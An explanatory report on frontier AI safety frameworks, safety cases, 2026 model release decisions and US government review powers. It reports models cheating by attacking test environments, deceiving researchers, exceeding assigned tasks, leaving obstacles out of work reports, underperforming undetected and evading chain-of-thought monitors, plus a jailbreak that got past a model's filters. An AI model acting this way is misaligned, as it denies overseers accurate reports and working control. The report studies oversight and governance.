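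OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) adds that the rules call for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet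 the Critical standard.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Testers also set lower "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

| Company | Who decides | Who can check or overrule | If a rival moves first |
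|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | Commits to holding back only while it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Management, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | May relax its safeguards after saying so publicly |
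| Google DeepMind | One or more internal councils | No holder of a veto named | May make its own safeguards depend on what others adopt |

OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. On paper, the board committee can stop a release even when the thresholds would allow it, under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, gained its powers over outside review in April 2026. It can have a Risk Report examined, which is a weaker check than the power to block a launch.

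Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest of the three. Under its framework, as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), response plans go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils, joined by "and/or". An outsider can't tell from this wording which council must agree, or what happens if two of them disagree.

The clauses about rivals all depend on marginal risk, the danger that one model adds to what is already available. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival's release had changed the situation, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI makes these judgements itself. Stelling and colleagues share Koessler and colleagues' worry that marginal-risk comparisons can weaken standards across the industry.

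An if-then rule also fails if the company misjudges whether the condition has been met. OpenAI underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it was not running its new monitoring on that model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company has since made that monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes about 20% more computing. It also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Axios reported in August (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but in late October it was still rating models under the April 2025 version.

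### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were well short of the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not provide the safeguards. Such promises were normal at the time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the first company policies and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment.

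Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's earlier promise to hold back on 24 February 2026. An appendix on competitors now limits that commitment to periods when Anthropic has a significant lead. A clarification in April added that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit, but does not require it to.

The old pledge was less absolute than commonly thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. To use this exception, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made the exception nearly the general rule.

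Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Thresholds had turned out to be blurrier than expected, because tests could show that a model was near one without settling whether it had crossed. In February 2026, for example, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also said that governments had been slow to regulate, and that some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting weights from a determined state, were probably beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

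Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine that he understood the change but worried about danger rising gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. That worry seems justified because a fixed threshold, even a blurry one, forces a company to make a decision at a particular time, unlike a periodic report. Painter also took the change as a sign that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI.

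The condition attached to the new commitment is a bigger problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have often released comparable models within weeks of each other, so none has a significant lead and the commitment would rarely apply. Kaplan's argument has force if rivals would carry on regardless, but every company in the race can make the same argument. Anthropic has still shown some restraint since the pledge ended, delaying the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks.

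### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

In December 2025, shortly before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so a large part of the shortfall can't be blamed on immature science.

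Vague wording was a major reason for the low scores. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps, including a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

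*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had made a similar complaint about OpenAI alone. It said the safeguards against misuse pointed in sensible directions, but that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

The scores measure written policies, and a company may act more or less carefully than its policy suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they assessed whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. The wording still matters because laws now build on it. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's procedures to both Californian and EU law. It is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate", so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep commitments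 vague.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, so a test score below a threshold is not enough on its own. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including for use inside the company.

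Heron's safety case might start from the claim that public access through a website will not lead to a mass-casualty attack. The developer then has to break the claim into parts it can support. Stelling and colleagues list three usual lines of argument:

- Inability: Heron can't do the dangerous thing. The evidence is a set of tests in which skilled people tried hard to get it to.
- Control: Heron might be able to, but filters, monitoring and restricted access would prevent the harm. The evidence comes from attacks on those protections.
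- Alignment: Heron is unlikely to attempt harmful actions of its own accord. The evidence is its behaviour in situations that would tempt a badly trained model.

Writing out the argument lets a reviewer find the step that fails. If the inability argument relies on the assumption that Heron performed as well as it could in the tests, somebody has to show that it didn't deliberately underperform. A threshold rule can leave that assumption unstated.

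On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

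Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers.

OpenAI both writes and approves these safety cases, whereas in nuclear power the operator writes the case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get access to unreleased models, training data and staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators can publish flaws they find in a case's argument, but OpenAI still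 decides whether to approve the case.

Later in the autumn, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common capability limits that any company could exceed only after proving that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how the limits would be enforced.

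### Claude Mythos Preview

Three release decisions from 2026 show how closely companies followed their written rules. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public, mainly because of its skill at hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In separate tests by UK AISI, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts.

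Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so no test score could have triggered a restriction. Executives chose to restrict the model after looking at the evidence, and most security specialists would probably call that decision sensible. But different executives, or the same ones with a rival's launch due the following week, could have decided to release the model without breaking any rule.

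### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a cyber threshold and applied it to GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine that had been made public more recently. Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

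The rating required OpenAI to show that its safeguards were strong enough, and the company published some of the evidence. When tested with a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol cheated in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

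These are large improvements, but 91.5% is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Astra also has filters and account monitoring to back up its refusals, and the 59% is only a rough guide to how much they need to catch, because real attempts aren't independent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected, and when they told it to sabotage certain tasks, it sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI stresses that the model was following instructions and that it broke fewer rules than Sol in ordinary tests. The results still weaken two of the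 arguments a safety case relies on, inability and control.

OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk and released Astra, the first model to receive its highest danger rating, Critical, on 3 September. It reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On 27 October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical, to all paying ChatGPT subscribers on its main plans. Terra's price per token is a tenth of Astra's, and its uses include routine work such as reading invoices. Both releases are consistent with the framework, because a Critical rating triggers safeguards but doesn't prohibit release.

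### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes a similar account to *The New York Times*. OpenAI's own explanation cited the model's trouble staying within scope and the way it reported its work to users.

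OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the scores it would have needed. That makes the decision hard to learn from, although it was probably the most costly of the three for the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask for an identifiable person who made the decision, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested, because they argue that a stop authority nobody has used is only a claim. OpenAI now has a date and a stop it has used, but no public number.

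The successor to GPT-6.1 gives some indication of the standard OpenAI applied. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to rate High for AI self-improvement, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models that recognise tests make the results more misleading with each release. Without the figures for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one.

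### Limited release as the middle option

Only selected users received access to Mythos Preview and the strongest functions of Astra. OpenAI tried a different form of limited release in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages and held back the larger versions for months, citing fears of automated fake news and spam. Between stages, partners studied how convincing the text was and how easily software could detect it. By the end, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the caution was exaggerated, and two graduate students had built a comparable model by August. OpenAI could not reverse any stage because it was publishing the model's weights, whereas today's limited releases run on the developer's servers.

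Anthropic chose partners for Mythos Preview according to how many people depend on their software. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with the Linux Foundation and companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. OpenAI sorts its security customers into tiers. It released GPT-6 Cyber first to a few customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing, and the model was due to reach the rest of that tier within weeks. On the same day, CNA reports, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to the whole tier. The companies chose who got access in both programmes, whereas government officials had a say in choosing partners for the GPT-5.6 Sol preview.

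Defenders gained much from the head start. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after searching its code with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from an earlier search with Opus 4.6. But a flaw remains a risk until somebody writes a patch and users install it. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws the company had found with it were still unpatched. Volunteers maintain a lot of important software, and finding flaws faster doesn't give them more time to fix them. The useful length of a limited release therefore depends on how fast people can patch. The developer can speed up patching with money and ready-made fixes, but can't control how long it takes.

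Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day it was announced. They got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor. The group apparently wanted to play with the model rather than attack anyone.

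A developer that widens access to help more defenders also makes a leak more likely, because every added partner brings more staff, passwords and suppliers. If each organisation had a hypothetical 1% chance per month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a month would be about 11% with 12 partners and about 39% with 50.

Limited release can end in wide deployment, as it did for GPT-2, or in a public version with more safeguards, as with Anthropic's later Fable models. It can also shrink until only the developer has access. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. The companies could then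 use capabilities that nobody else could test or defend against. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risks.

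## United States government review before release in 2026

None of the company frameworks gives a government a say in release decisions, but in June 2026 the US government delayed new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. No law required the government to approve a launch, and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any such requirement. Until then, the government's role in release decisions had been mainly voluntary testing.

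### Testing by agreement

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these let government evaluators examine models before and after public release. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models are able to do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

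CAISI could not block a launch. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

The White House was already considering something stronger. In *Kicking the Tires*, published the day CAISI announced the new agreements, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the president probably had no power to make review compulsory. The Defense Production Act lets him put defence contracts first, subsidise production and collect information from industry, but they thought none of these powers covered an order to hand over a model. They also expected courts to reject any attempt to stretch emergency-powers or communications law to cover one. They did not list export control law, which the Commerce Department used just over five weeks later.

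Ball and Frazier wanted developers to voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before general release. If the tests revealed a serious cyber danger, CAISI would tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, CISA's director could use an emergency fund to help towns, small firms and others find and fix their security weaknesses. They thought developers would agree, because a company that skipped the test would look very bad if its model were then used in an attack, particularly just before an election. The delay would be useful even though nobody could stop the release, because defenders would get a warning and some money.

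### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the deadline at 1 August.

The agencies first had to build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, but must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this leaves the final determination with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST, CAISI's parent institute. The benchmark covers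 cyberattacks but not the other two harms that worry governments, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
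- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early in order to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before a limited release, although Breaking Defense (2026) described them as 30 days before publication. Suppose Heron is covered and its developer gives the government access on 1 September. The first banks and electricity companies could then have to wait until 1 October, and the public would wait longer. The order sets no limit on the partner stage. It also does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find, so it contains no decision rule.

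Breaking Defense also reports that the NSA must run its benchmarking whether or not developers cooperate. This requirement probably matters most for models already on sale, because the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This statement limits only the powers that agencies could claim under that section. A later clause preserves any authority they already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department kept its power over exports.

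### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were one model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Fable was open to the public, while Mythos went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour at once.

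On Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

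Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although Americans could still legally use them, because the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that automated jobs stopped halfway through and that companies hurried to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The move to Chinese models was an awkward result, since The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* links the directive to fears of misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

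The administration explained itself only briefly, citing national security and a fear that hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

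Anthropic complied but objected on three grounds. First, it disputed the danger, saying that in its own tests less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic supported this argument from marginal risk by explaining that it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. By its account, the Amazon researchers got some of these borderline requests through, but not the attacks the filters are meant to stop.

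Second, Anthropic objected to the standard. It doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that recalling a product over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it also objected to the procedure and wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

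The comparison with weaker models is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, because others could repeat it if they had the Amazon report. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from the result, and the government does not appear to have published its own assessment. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the suspension and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public knows of this verdict only through Anthropic, because the White House had by then told CAISI to stop publishing.

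CAISI seems to have had little influence on the outcome. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, but that the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Bove adds, citing Politico, that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This does not show that the security worry was a pretext, but an unexplained order against a company already in dispute with the government was bound to raise that suspicion.

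On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline. In a letter quoted by The Straits Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the models no longer needed an export licence. He said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models and to report malicious activity. It had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, a commitment that goes well beyond the problem Amazon had found.

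Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the added restrictions as part of the agreement with the government. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, fast notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

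Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the jailbreak. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first two measures. The scale could become the basis of a decision rule only if governments and developers also agreed on what score justifies a suspension.

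### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, but offered a limited preview instead. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. It said it was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

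This wording suggests that officials received a list of customers, whereas Sam Altman's reported remark to staff about access "customer by customer" suggests that officials approved each one. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

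The delay lasted 12 days, slightly less than the shorter period Ball and Frazier had proposed. It was far less disruptive than the intervention against Fable because nobody had yet built anything on the model. OpenAI might have agreed to such a request at any time, for the reputational reasons Ball and Frazier describe. But the request came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best model offline, and OpenAI would reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused.

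The two cases also differ in how much early testing helped the developer. Government testers examined Fable before its launch, but the Commerce Department still suspended it three days afterwards, so Anthropic's cooperation gave it no assurance. If Heron's developer gives officials a month with the model and they raise no objection, the executive order does not specify whether the developer can rely on their silence.

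### An unpublished framework and a public accord

The agencies reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August, but the White House did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still secret more than a month later. The case for keeping the benchmark's questions secret doesn't extend to the rest of the framework. A developer planning a launch needs a deadline for the government's answer, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and a procedure for disputing a result, and publishing these would not help an attacker.

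On 29 September Trump took a more public step by signing an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose xAI had become part of SpaceX. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the accord's main commitments. Each company would put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent outside auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, turning the steps into law over time might make sense.

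Some signatories were already doing some of what the accord covers. Its reported terms give the government no access to unreleased models and no say over their launch, so it is closer to the companies' own frameworks than to the testing agreements. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust companies so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents.

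The accord acquired dates on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's summary:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways |
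| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

On this timetable, the companies choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The summary mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Who runs the testing centre

CAISI lost much of its public role during this period. In June, administration officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times. They also had it remove the announcement of its May agreements. Some officials resented this, believing that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged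 the administration to preserve CAISI's power, while Sacks and other advisers warned that an overzealous process would slow deployment no matter who ran it. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together on the policy. At the end of June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported ban on publishing (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

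The centre has had little money or stable leadership to help it defend its position. The White House removed one director in April, four days into his job, and his successor resigned after a few months. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding for fiscal 2026 at $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. That is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's because it counts half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. Kratsios told Congress that more money would help the centre recruit specialists who can earn much more in industry. The difference may already show in the two institutes' results, as Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic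 published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos credit UK AISI with discovering several weaknesses and CAISI with none.

In the autumn the administration renamed its AI testing agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The agency had begun under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

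Supporters of the move think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and perhaps funding. That is a fair point, since its tests apparently counted for little over the summer. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury its findings, and outsiders could not tell while CAISI publishes nothing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, according to the fuller version of the Associated Press story carried by América TeVé.

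### How close this came to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system in all but name, though no single step did. In its view, they let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public may have them. The administration says the programme is voluntary. The executive order supports that account, but Lutnick's statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" does not.

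For OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 episode was much like applying for a licence, since the company showed officials the model, waited, and launched it after they agreed. But an ordinary licensing law also tells the applicant what it has to prove, how long the authority may take and where to appeal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had any of that in June, so the process may not count as licensing. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the return of Anthropic's models but saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Two interventions within a month are also weak evidence of a settled system.

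The more serious complaint is that the government's discretion is unchecked. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee a new model before an election and withholds it from the other, or that holds back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It objects that, without published rules, nobody outside the government could tell a justified restriction from a corrupt one.

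Ball and Frazier's voluntary approach holds up better after these events than one might expect. A short test before launch, followed by help for defenders, would still be useful, and developers have shown they will accept a delay of about two weeks. But the proposal relied on publicly disclosed, objective evaluations, and the government later classified the benchmark and silenced the testers. Ball and Frazier also hoped that cooperation would prevent compulsory rules, but Anthropic received a compulsory order after it had cooperated.

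A closed process could favour large companies over time. Anthropic can lend the government engineers and computing power during a review, and it is writing the jailbreak scale with three of the largest technology companies. A developer with 30 employees can do neither, and it may not know the officials who choose trusted partners. Early access also benefits the partners, who can secure their systems before their competitors see the model. So far, though, the known harm has been to two of the biggest developers, which lost some customers to rivals.

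In late June, before either model was fully available, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to codify a review process. Several senators have asked the White House for information about the unpublished framework, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would write some of the government's powers over frontier models into law.

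## Legal power to refuse, suspend or withdraw a model

A law that codified government review would have to settle what the administration left open in June: who decides, what that official must find, how long the decision may take, what happens if no decision is made, and who can overturn it. By December 2026, members of Congress had introduced three bills that address most of these questions, and Anthropic had offered lawmakers its own draft. The European Commission already has the power to take a model off the European market.

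### Five designs

Of these five, only the American AI Security Act would delay a launch while officials examine the model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

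The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep a working way to stop their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order it to slow or shut down the system. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. Because this power depends on an incident, it is more like a product recall than a requirement for approval before release.

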